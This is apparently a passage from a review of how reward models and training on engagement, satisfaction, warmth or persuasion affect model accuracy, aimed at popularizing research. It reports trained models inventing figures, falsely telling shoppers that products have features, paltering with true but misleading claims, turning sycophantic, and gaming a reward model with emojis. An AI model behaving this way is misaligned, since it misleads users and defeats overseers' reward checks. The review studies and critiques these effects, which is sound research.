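A reward can also encourage distortion by favouring text that lacks detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). In their example, the claim that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing visceral fat becomes "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

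They used a language model to rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both texts then show the effects of rewriting. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged the pairs. People also judged 100 pairs per feature, with three votes on each pair.

Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, mostly because they chose the altered answers more often than people did. For flattery, people chose the altered answer roughly 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. The general-purpose models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

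The training data may partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the answer with jargon had won 54.4% of the time. Training can enlarge a small imbalance like this, as with the 60:40 split in the worked example. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was 0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

The result for vagueness is the most relevant to popularization. "Coffee supports brain health" is vague in this sense because it leaves out who drank the coffee and what the researchers measured. But the vague answers in this study also made more claims than the specific ones, so the reward models may have been responding to breadth of coverage. Most of the questions were also about research on language processing, not health. Vagueness is different from caution, so the study can't show how a reward model would treat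 hedges such as "may".

### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the evidence

A personal hedge describes how sure the answerer is, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra." An evidence hedge uses cautious wording to report the limits of the evidence, as in "Coffee drinking was associated with higher memory scores," which describes what a study found. Either kind of hedge can appear without the other.

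| | Keeps the association | Turns it into a cause |
|---|---|---|
| No personal hedge | The study found that coffee drinkers had slightly higher memory scores. | The study found that coffee improves memory. |
| Personal hedge | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the study found that coffee drinkers had slightly higher memory scores. | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the study found that coffee improves memory. |

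The best summary is at the top left, because a model given the abstract doesn't need to express doubt about what the abstract says. A reward that penalizes personal hedges moves the model from the bottom row to the top, which does no harm here. The harm comes from moving from left to right, which Fein and colleagues' test does not measure.

One reason to expect the penalty to carry over is that words such as "may", "might" and "perhaps" appear in both kinds of hedge, so a reward model could learn to mark them down wherever they occur. Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of uncertainty in rejected texts but didn't distinguish whose uncertainty it was, so their counts don't settle this.

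But raters may also dislike personal hedges because they can signal that the answer may be wrong, as when someone asks for the capital of Australia and the reply begins "I'm not entirely sure". An evidence hedge such as "The study suggests" can instead make a writer sound well informed. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, most people who chose a wording for a research result preferred one that began with this phrase, and Bott and colleagues found that caveats did not make science news less interesting. A reward model trained on such readers' choices might well give higher scores to answers with evidence hedges.

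### The closest existing tests

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating hedges about evidence. They had four recent models revise paragraphs from computer science papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The models often added qualifications, such as statements that a result does not by itself establish a conclusion. Another model then deleted only the qualifications, which produced 144 pairs of passages with and without them.

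Two language models acting as peer reviewers scored both versions from 1 to 10. Deleting the qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.82 and the soundness score by 1.12. The models therefore rewarded caution, even though two PhD students who examined 60 of the added qualifications agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information.

Some of the drop may reflect lost content, since it was 0.41 points when the deletion removed less than 15% of the words and 1.24 when it removed more than 23%. The judges were also reviewing scientific writing, and one of their criteria was whether the claims matched the evidence. They might choose differently if asked which paragraph a general reader would enjoy. Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's revisions found the ones written for reviewers harder to read than versions that were only polished, and thought the authors sounded less certain in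 them.

Zamaraeva and colleagues used actual reward models, but to study a different feature. They wanted to know why recent papers contain so many sentences of the form "X rather than Y". They had four Skywork reward models, including the three that Fein and colleagues tested, score sentences from papers with and without the "rather than" clause. They also replaced the clause with a neutral one of about the same length, to check that the models were not just rewarding longer sentences.

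The reward models favoured the construction. Writers sometimes use it to limit a claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", so a reward model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" might still reward some careful scientific wording. But only about a tenth of the uses sampled from 2026 papers disclaimed a stronger claim or rejected a belittling description of the work, so the overall result mostly concerns other kinds of contrast.

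The way a reward model scores hedges can also change by accident. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the correlation between a reward model's preferences and which answer contained more hedges rose from near zero (0.07) to 0.26 after training on pairs in which the politer answer was always preferred. The polite answers happened to contain 37% more hedges. They were also longer and often had exclamation marks, so hedging was only one of several features the reward model could have learned to favor.

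Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that every reward penalizes every kind of caution. It is well documented that open reward models penalize personal hedges. For evidence hedges, the few related results suggest the opposite, but they come from academic text and from judges or features that differ from those a developer of a popularizing model would need to test.

### Building minimal pairs from the coffee finding

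The missing test is easy to run. The developer puts the Danish coffee finding in the prompt, asks for an explanation for general readers, and has the reward model score two explanations that differ in one respect.

| Feature | Faithful version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Daily coffee drinking was associated with slightly higher memory scores. | Daily coffee drinking was responsible for slightly higher memory scores. |
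| Certainty | Coffee may protect memory. | Coffee will protect memory. |
| Population | Older Danes who drank coffee daily had slightly higher memory scores. | Older people who drank coffee daily had slightly higher memory scores. |
| Tense | Older Danes who drank coffee daily had slightly higher memory scores. | Older Danes who drink coffee daily have slightly higher memory scores. |
| Size | Older Danes who drank coffee daily had slightly higher memory scores. | Older Danes who drank coffee daily had much higher memory scores. |

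Both versions in each row have the same number of words, so a preference for short or long answers can't explain a difference in score. To write more pairs, the developer can take cue words from the scale of claim strength. For instance, *Causal Language in Observational Studies* lists "linked with" as a sign of correlation and "contribute to" as a sign of a definite cause.

Testing a whole caveat requires a different control, because deleting the caveat also shortens the text. The developer can follow Zamaraeva and colleagues and score three versions. One ends with "The study cannot show that coffee was the cause." Another ends with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "The researchers published their results in a scientific journal." The third has no added sentence. If the version with the caveat scores lower than the one with the neutral sentence, the reward model is penalizing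 the caution and not the length.

Testing only observational studies would give a perfect result to a reward model that liked cautious wording everywhere. The set should therefore include findings for which the causal version is right. Suppose a second invented study had randomly assigned older Danes to drink coffee or not, and the coffee drinkers' memory scores had come out slightly higher. Now "was responsible for" is the better wording, and "was associated with" understates the result. The scores might look like this:

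| Source in the prompt | Score for "was responsible for" minus score for "was associated with" | What the gap should be |
|---|---|---|
| Observational study | +0.4 | Negative |
| Randomized trial | +1.0 | Positive |

The average of the two gaps, 0.7, measures how much the reward model favors causal wording regardless of the evidence. Half the difference between them, 0.3, measures how much its scores respond to how the study was done. Because 0.7 is larger than 0.3, this imaginary reward model would still reward exaggerating the observational study's findings.

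The set also needs some pairs in which the hedge is unnecessary. A model can hedge to avoid being marked wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, lowers the reward for answers with too many hedges of the form "X or Y". A developer who raised the reward for every "may" could train a model to add doubts that aren't in the source.

Single sentences are easy to edit by hand, but a hedge may affect the reward differently in a full summary. For longer texts, a language model can add or remove hedges using the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, and someone should check that nothing else has changed.

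Testing a feature's effect on the score in both directions also helps. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a pair of answers, add a suspected feature to the lower-scoring one and remove it from the higher-scoring one. They accept the feature as an explanation only if the first score rises and the second falls. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for the preferences of three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. A developer who infers from a few high-scoring summaries that the reward model rewards bold claims could easily be wrong.

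People should also judge the same pairs. If they and the reward model both prefer the causal version, better preference data would have to come from raters who check the source. If only the reward model prefers it, the problem is how the reward model learned from its data.

After direct preference optimization there is no separate reward model to test, but the developer can recover the reward gap from the language model itself. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives:

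> r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(p(A)/q(A)) − log(p(B)/q(B))]

To calculate the reward gap, the developer only needs the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to each version. If the reference model found the two coffee sentences equally likely and the trained model makes the causal one 54.6 times as likely as the other, then with a β of 0.1 the gap is 0.4. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes a study that found a bias towards highly certain answers both in a reward model and in a model trained with direct preference optimization. An audit is therefore still needed when training doesn't use a separate reward model.

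## What happened when models were trained on audience reactions

An audit can show which way a reward pushes a model, but researchers have to train the model to find out how far it moves. They have trained models on Reddit votes, simulated likes, real clicks and real conversations. Two of these experiments also measured some form of accuracy. Accuracy often fell, but not for every model or audience, and neither experiment used summaries of research.

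### What readers voted for and what models added

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, because a popular question brings votes to all of its answers. For 900 questions, they chose four real answers ranging from one of the least popular to one of the most popular. They then asked four language models to answer the same questions at four target levels of engagement.

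One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored all the answers, including its own, on three qualities. Logic covered structure, evidence, depth of reasoning and attention to counterarguments; affect covered emotion and appeals to shared values; and expression covered readability, rhetorical devices and quotable lines. The table shows how closely each score tracked engagement, which means votes for the real answers and the level the researchers had asked for in DeepSeek's answers.

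| Answers | Logic | Affect | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, subjective questions | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Real, objective questions | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, subjective questions | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek, objective questions | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that readers respond to emotion and expression, while models rely too much on explicit reasoning. When asked for a more engaging answer, the models added claims, evidence and causal explanations. But DeepSeek also added emotion and style, only slightly less consistently. The real votes correlated only weakly with each of the three qualities. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in rank, and the correlations for emotion account for less than 1%. Much of the remaining variation may come from who wrote the answer, when they posted it and how many people saw it.

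The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, so each pattern's effect on accuracy can only be inferred. A model trained on votes would probably lose accuracy by leaving things out. For example, it might write "Coffee keeps your memory sharp" and omit "among 412 Danish adults aged 60 to 75," which would make the sentence less quotable. Popular answers had slightly lower logic scores, but those scores combined qualifications with other factors, so it's unclear whether the qualifications themselves reduced votes.

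A different problem would arise if the models followed their own idea of an engaging answer, because they would add claims that the source may not support. Adding a mechanism, such as how caffeine protects brain cells, can also make a correlation read like a cause. But extra evidence would make a summary more accurate if it came from the study.

Votes may also favour different answers from those people choose in the side-by-side comparisons that developers usually collect. When 100 university students compared ordinary model answers with answers written by people, the majority preferred the model's answer in 60% of pairs. They usually recognised the person's answer, judging it more human in 93% of pairs.

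### Training on Reddit votes

Scott and Roberts built their reward model from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. They trained it on about 360,000 comments to predict whether a comment would do well relative to the one above it, and it was right 71% of the time on comments outside its training data. One comment labelled a success reads "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning." This is a confident causal claim with no evidence, which is normal in a Reddit thread but not something a popularizer should learn.

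They then used reinforcement learning to train six models in two ways. In the first, the models replied to ordinary chats from a collection called UltraChat, so Reddit influenced them only through the reward. In the second, the models replied to Reddit conversations. If accuracy fell only in the second case, the Reddit text would be the likely cause, but if it fell in both, the reward would be more likely.

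The two relevant tests were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Higher scores are better on both, so −23 is better than −35.

| Model | TruthfulQA: before / chats / Reddit | MMLU: before / chats / Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 | 39.3% / 39.1% / 36.9% |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 | 65.3% / 64.3% / 62.3% |
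| Llama 8B | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 | 54.1% / 53.7% / 53.2% |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 | 19.8% / 19.2% / 19.5% |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 | 23.3% / 22.9% / 22.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 | 24.8% / 24.1% / 24.3% |

In Scott and Roberts's table, all six TruthfulQA scores fell after training on chats, but only three fell after training on Reddit conversations. The other three, all for Pythia models, rose, two of them by a lot. The table therefore doesn't support their statement that factuality fell consistently in all conditions.

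Those two large improvements are poor evidence that the models became more truthful. Pythia 1B has 14 times as many parameters as Pythia 70M, yet after training on Reddit text they scored −5.436 and −5.435. They also had identical scores, to three decimals, on a test of social bias. Both models may have collapsed into writing much the same thing, or there may have been a mistake in the scoring. Of the other four models, three got worse after training on Reddit text and one got better.

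The drops in score are hard to interpret too, because Scott and Roberts never define the score. TruthfulQA results are usually reported as percentages, but a value such as −23 looks like a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text. If so, a drop from −23 to −35 means that the model now gives the reference answer a probability about 160,000 times lower.

That result may have little to do with truth, even though it sounds disastrous. The log-likelihood of a sentence is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its tokens, so a change in style that shifts each token's value slightly shifts the total a lot. A model that has learned to chat will give a lower probability to any dry sentence, true or false.

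Suppose training lowered a model's score for a true answer from −23 to −35, and its score for a false answer from −22 to −37. The true answer's score fell by 12, yet the model went from favouring the false answer to favouring the true one. The gap between the scores of true and false answers is therefore what matters, and the paper doesn't establish that its score measures this gap.

The size of the falls is another reason for doubt. The reward was a probability, so it ran from 0 to 1, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model had a β of 0.5. At the optimum, this combination can change an answer's log-likelihood by at most 2. Five of the six falls after training on chats were between 8 and 14. If these are log-likelihoods of whole answers, most of the change was a side effect of training that the reward didn't require.

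Scott and Roberts use the MMLU results to argue that the models had not simply forgotten facts. Scores fell by at most one point after training on chats and three after training on Reddit conversations. This is reasonable evidence that the Falcon and Llama models kept their knowledge. It isn't informative for the Pythia models, because they started at 20% to 25% and random guessing among four options gives 25%.

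Even if the models forgot nothing, that wouldn't show that Reddit's voters prefer falsehoods. A model's choice among four options depends much less on style than the probability it gives a whole sentence does. To show that the votes were responsible, the researchers would have needed to train the same models for just as long on the same chats, with a reward unrelated to popularity, and compare the results.

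The training on chats did improve the models in some ways. Five of the six became less toxic, and five became less inclined to agree with the user. In a side experiment, Scott and Roberts gave the reward model each comment's community and posting time, which helped it predict votes better. But Falcon 1B, trained with this improved predictor, became more toxic and more inclined to agree with users than before training. So a developer can't pick a reward model just by how well it predicts engagement.

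### Training on simulated likes

The social media task in El and Zou's experiment is closer to popularization, because the model had to turn a news article into a post. Its instructions were to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. The twenty simulated personas, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, then chose between two posts. They saw the posts but not the article, so they could not penalize an invented detail.

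El and Zou compared two training methods. The first fine-tuned the model on the posts that most personas had chosen. The second, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each persona had thought of the two posts, to teach it why a post had won.

They also repeated the experiment with a second audience. Each persona in it had only an age, sex, income, education level and urban or rural home instead of a short biography. In the table, "wins" is how often the trained model's post beat the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. "Invented figures" is the share of posts containing a number or quantity that wasn't in the article.

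| Model and training | Biographies: wins | Biographies: invented figures | Profiles: wins | Profiles: invented figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | – | 2.70% |
| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% | 52.4% | 2.38% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 55.7% | 4.79% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | – | 5.86% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% | 55.1% | 4.39% |
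| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 55.8% | 5.66% |

The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media. This is the relative increase for Qwen with text feedback, where the rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In a test set of 1,024 articles, that is a rise from about 17 posts with invented figures to about 49.

Qwen's count nearly tripled, which is a real deterioration and too large to put down to chance in which posts the model happened to write. But the percentage increase looks so large mainly because the starting rate was so low. Llama's count fell from about 80 posts to 57, which was still more than Qwen's after training. El and Zou give an average increase of 71% across both models and both methods. Averaging the changes in percentage points instead gives an increase of about half a point.

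With the second audience, the share of posts with invented figures fell in three of the four cases. The measurements are noisy, however. The untrained models had the same task in both versions, but Llama's rate was 7.78% in one and 5.86% in the other. The 2.25-point drop for Llama with text feedback is not much larger than that 1.92-point difference. The paper's error margins don't include this variation because they come from running the automatic check three times on the same posts.

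Only Qwen with text feedback got clearly worse with both audiences. Training on winning posts alone made Qwen worse with one audience and slightly better with the other. The extra practice in predicting the personas' thoughts may have caused some of the decline, in which case the popularity of the posts doesn't fully explain it.

### What the count of invented figures leaves out

El and Zou use the word "disinformation" more narrowly than usual, for posts that GPT-4o judges to introduce numbers or other quantitative claims that the source doesn't contain.

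In one example, an article about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta reported that at least 78 people had died. The untrained model's post gave no death toll. The model trained on winning posts wrote "at least 78", and the one trained with text feedback wrote that the attack had killed 80.

This last version rounds the number up and drops "at least", which told readers that the count might rise. The figure of 80 may have been true, but the article didn't support it. The check catches the new number, but it would probably have passed "killing 78", which also drops "at least". "Coffee keeps your memory sharp" contains no number to check.

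A model can also improve on this measure by using fewer numbers, so Llama's posts may have become vaguer rather than more careful. To tell which, the researchers would have had to report what share of the figures in each set of posts were wrong, not just how many posts contained a wrong one.

People checked only a small part of the results. For 49 products, 38 participants chose between a sales pitch from the untrained Llama and one from the Llama trained with text feedback. They picked the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among the simulated customers, which is good evidence that the gain in sales appeal was real. The social media posts had no such test.

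There is some reason to doubt it would have worked as well. Zhang and colleagues had four language models judge real answers from the question-and-answer sites, and the correlations between the models' judgments and the actual order of popularity ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. These models weren't playing personas, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's likes as a substitute for readers' likes.

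The human test of GPT-4o's check for invented figures covered 20 posts, ten that GPT-4o had flagged and ten that it had passed. The human labels differed from GPT-4o's on one post in each group. Ten passed posts are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o misses an invented figure. Because it passed more than 90% of all the posts, even a low miss rate could mean that the totals leave out many posts with invented figures.

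The sales and election tasks produced a more consistent change, mostly in tone. Populist language in campaign statements increased by one to six points with both models, both methods and both audiences. Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose in every case but stayed below 4%. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Invented figures in campaign statements increased with the first audience but didn't change on average with the second.

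### Whether engagement was the cause

In El and Zou's experiments, Qwen fabricated more after training on an audience's choices, even when instructed to be faithful. This isn't inevitable, since Llama's posts won more likes after training while containing fewer invented figures. Anyone training a popularizer on engagement should take the risk seriously, but can't use these results to predict how large the effect will be.

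Neither experiment had a control that could separate the effect of pleasing an audience from the effect of further training. El and Zou could have trained a comparison model on posts picked at random from the same pairs, for the same number of steps. If that model had invented as many figures as the one trained on winning posts, the cause would be repeated training on a model's own writing.

The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model might keep better track of the article, or it might be better at finding whatever the audience likes. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

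The most important gap for popularization is that neither experiment checked the model's text against research papers to count lost hedges, correlations turned into causes or overgeneralizations. No published experiment appears to have done this with a model trained on audience reactions. The newer work comes close in other ways. For example, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for changing a juror's belief in a simulated courtroom, and fabrications rose more than fourfold. However, that experiment tested persuasion, where the model has a side to argue.

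### Clicks and conversations with real users

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a way to steer a model towards engaging wording as it writes headlines, without training it on preferences. With no other constraint, this steering often made the headlines exaggerated, more emotional or falsely secretive. Also steering the model away from clickbait kept the headlines closer to the articles, and they still scored as more engaging than before. The evidence is mostly examples, and a higher score for engaging wording doesn't show that more readers would click.

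Meta trained a language model on actual clicks, as described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took pairs of old advertisements that differed only in their text and treated the version with the higher click rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used its scores to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. In a ten-week randomized test with about 35,000 advertisers, those given the new model had a click rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained only to imitate good advertisements.

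That test measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements created, but not whether the text was accurate. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use and could edit them first, so someone who knew the product could remove a false claim. Readers of an automatic research summary wouldn't have that safeguard.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer effort at Meta. The team trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and tested the later ones on real users. In week-long tests, new versions raised the breadth of engagement by up to 8.8% and its depth by up to 19.4%.

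They also compared the seventh version with Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size. It did worse on all the tests in the comparison, including these:

| Test | General-purpose Llama | Engagement-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| GPQA, advanced science | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| MATH, difficult mathematics | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| MBPP, programming | 86.0% | 66.6% |

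These losses are much larger than most of those in the Reddit experiment, but training for engagement may not be the cause. The two models had different fine-tuning data, and a model trained on conversation instead of programming will probably get worse at programming. The seventh version also came before the public launch, so its training relied on annotators and internal testers rather than the public's behaviour. None of the tests measured truthfulness or hedging.

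Later in the project, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts, an unusually high win rate. Yet the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and the model had started to overuse emojis. It had learned to score well with the reward model instead of engaging users. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

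A model trained to make information engaging could learn to exaggerate in the same way, and lose accuracy without gaining any readers. To catch unwanted habits early, Nie and colleagues count features such as length, formatting and emojis in the chosen and rejected answers, and again in the model's output after each stage of training. To detect exaggeration, a developer could also count cautious terms such as "may", "suggests" and "associated with".

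## What happened when models were trained for satisfaction, warmth or persuasion

Researchers have also trained models to satisfy users, sound warm and change people's minds. These goals overlap with engagement, and the experiments tested accuracy more thoroughly than the experiments on votes and likes did. Accuracy usually fell, but apparently for different reasons, some of which would not apply to a model that explains research.

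### Satisfied shoppers and false product claims

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this indifference in two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning on user satisfaction. The models acted as shop assistants. A customer choosing among three products could see only their prices, while the model also had a list of each product's features.

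The customer asked about one feature, such as whether a television had an OLED screen. The researchers listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or left the feature unspecified. They chose the cheapest product because a customer is happiest to hear that it has everything. They ran 3,600 tests, using three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. Another language model then classified the assistant's claims. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

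| Feature in the model's list | Before: claimed present / unknown / absent | After: claimed present / unknown / absent |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% / 8.8% / 3.7% | 97.8% / 1.0% / 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% / 62.3% / 16.8% | 84.5% / 9.7% / 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% / 26.3% / 61.9% | 67.9% / 6.3% / 25.8% |

Liang and colleagues summarize the link between the list and the claims with a statistic called Cramér's V. For a table with three rows and three columns, the formula is:

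> V = √(χ² / 2N)

N is the number of replies. To get χ² (chi-squared), you first work out each cell's expected count, which is the number of replies it would contain if the claims were unrelated to the list. For each cell, you square the difference between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count, then you add up the results. V is 0 if the model makes the same mix of claims whatever is in the list, and 1 if its claim can always be predicted from the list and the list from its claim.

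V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Before training, about 40% of replies claimed that the feature was present, but the rate ranged from 12% to 88% depending on the list. After training, the overall rate was 83% and the range was only 68% to 98%. By the same calculation, V fell from 0.43 to 0.21 for Llama 2.

V doesn't show what kind of error a model makes, since an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would also score 0. In the table, nearly all of the change was towards the answer customers wanted. The unspecified cases are the closest to popularization. For example, an observational study leaves open whether coffee improves memory, but a model with this habit might say that it does.

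### Whether the model still had the right answer

Liang and colleagues tested whether the trained model had simply become worse at reading the list. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the features, treated the probability it assigned to an answer as its belief, and compared these beliefs with what it told customers.

Their measure is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between belief and claim. It is close to 0 if a model's claims follow its beliefs, and also if they consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's would. It is close to 1 if the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. The measure rose by 0.285 after training (confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Claims that a feature was present increased most when the model gave its presence a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused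 about it.

This is fairly good evidence that the information was still available to the model. However, a multiple-choice answer is another output, so it may not show what the model relies on when it talks to a customer. The measure also rises whenever a model says yes almost every time, so it can't distinguish indifference from a strong habit of saying yes. The model was not completely indifferent, because it still reported a feature as missing far more often when it really was missing.

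An earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (2025), is evidence that training on ratings does not always have this effect. Evaluators rated the advice after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as how the purchase turned out. Models trained on these ratings gave more useful advice than models trained on immediate ratings, and users were still highly satisfied. The problem therefore seems to be collecting ratings before anyone can find out that the advice was wrong.

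### Misleading statements that are true or hedged

Liang and colleagues also counted several kinds of misleading language. One was paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead, for example by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shopping scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8% after training and became nearly twice as harmful to the customer, by their estimate. A popularizer can also palter, for example by writing that coffee drinkers in the Danish study "had higher memory scores", which is true but omits that the difference was slight.

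Another category, weasel words (vague qualifiers), rose by 26.8%. One of the paper's examples is "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." In a summary of research, "suggest" and "may" could be worth keeping. The trained Llama 2 used similar wording to mislead. Given a list that didn't specify the screen type of two televisions, the model told a customer who wanted OLED that both "could potentially" deliver deeper blacks. Training for satisfaction may therefore add hedges while making answers less accurate, and a simple count of cautious words wouldn't show the loss of accuracy.

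These results depend on another model's judgments of what is misleading. Those judgments matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but the raters agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The models also used more misleading language on tasks they had not been trained on, though the increases were much smaller than in shopping, the task used for training. The four kinds of misleading language rose by about 8% to 10% across 100 other assistant roles and by about 4% to 10% on political questions.

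### Training for a warm tone

An answer can be warm without making false claims. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be warm changes only its tone. Sycophancy here means affirming what users believe whether or not it is correct.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to be warmer without changing its meaning or accuracy. The new answers had more empathy, validation and informal language. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate these answers. They used no reward or preference data, so the experiment tests how learning to sound warm affects a model, but not whether training on users' ratings would make it sound warm.

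The models answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some questions, the user also made a personal remark, such as saying they were sad, or gave a wrong answer that they said they believed. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

| Question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No addition | 7.4 |
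| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Wrong belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports 10 to 30 points more errors. The average increases for sadness and wrong beliefs are near the bottom of that range, and the average for plain questions, 7.4 points, is below it. Even that is a large increase, because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

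Sycophancy, such as agreeing with a sad user who says the earth is flat, explains only part of the increase in errors. The warm models also made more errors when the user hadn't stated any belief. They did about as well as the original models on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

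### What the cold-tone control rules out

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

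The control rules out the idea that training on these conversations reduces accuracy whatever the style of the answers. The comparison is cleanest for the Qwen and Llama models, whose warm and cold versions had identical training settings. The two versions of GPT-4o needed different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes a model. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap on plain questions from 7.4 points to 7.0, so length explains little of it.

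The control can't show that warmth itself did the harm, because cold rewrites are also more direct and concise than the original answers, and those changes may help accuracy. Training a model on the original answers would show how much of the loss came from the warm rewriting, but the follow-up tests did not include that comparison.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used controls trained on the same data and reached a different conclusion. It attributes much of the loss of accuracy after fine-tuning on this kind of conversation to distribution shift, a mismatch between the new training text and what the model had learned before, and less of it to the warm rewriting. Both results can be right if training on the conversations lowers accuracy and a terse style offsets that loss.

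The newer paper also tested reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, which is closer to how a developer would train for user approval. This made models more empathetic but weakened their factual recall and their honesty about what they believed. Overall, the effects depended on the task, the model and the training method. Training for warmth is a real risk to accuracy, but 7.4 points is probably too high an estimate of the accuracy lost to tone alone.

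### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The largest of these experiments tested persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared these participants with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

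The researchers tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. The first was to fine-tune them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second was to choose their replies with a reward model, built from GPT-4o and trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people would change their minds. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Rejection sampling selects replies the same way, but the researchers did not then train the model on the selected replies.

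| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the models more accurate, although it barely made them more persuasive. One possible reason is that some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the smaller Llama model trained on them. Choosing training examples for their effect on an audience doesn't have to lower accuracy if the examples come from a more accurate source.

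Selection by the reward model lowered accuracy only slightly. Changing the instructions lowered it more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. OpenAI's own training may also have lowered accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

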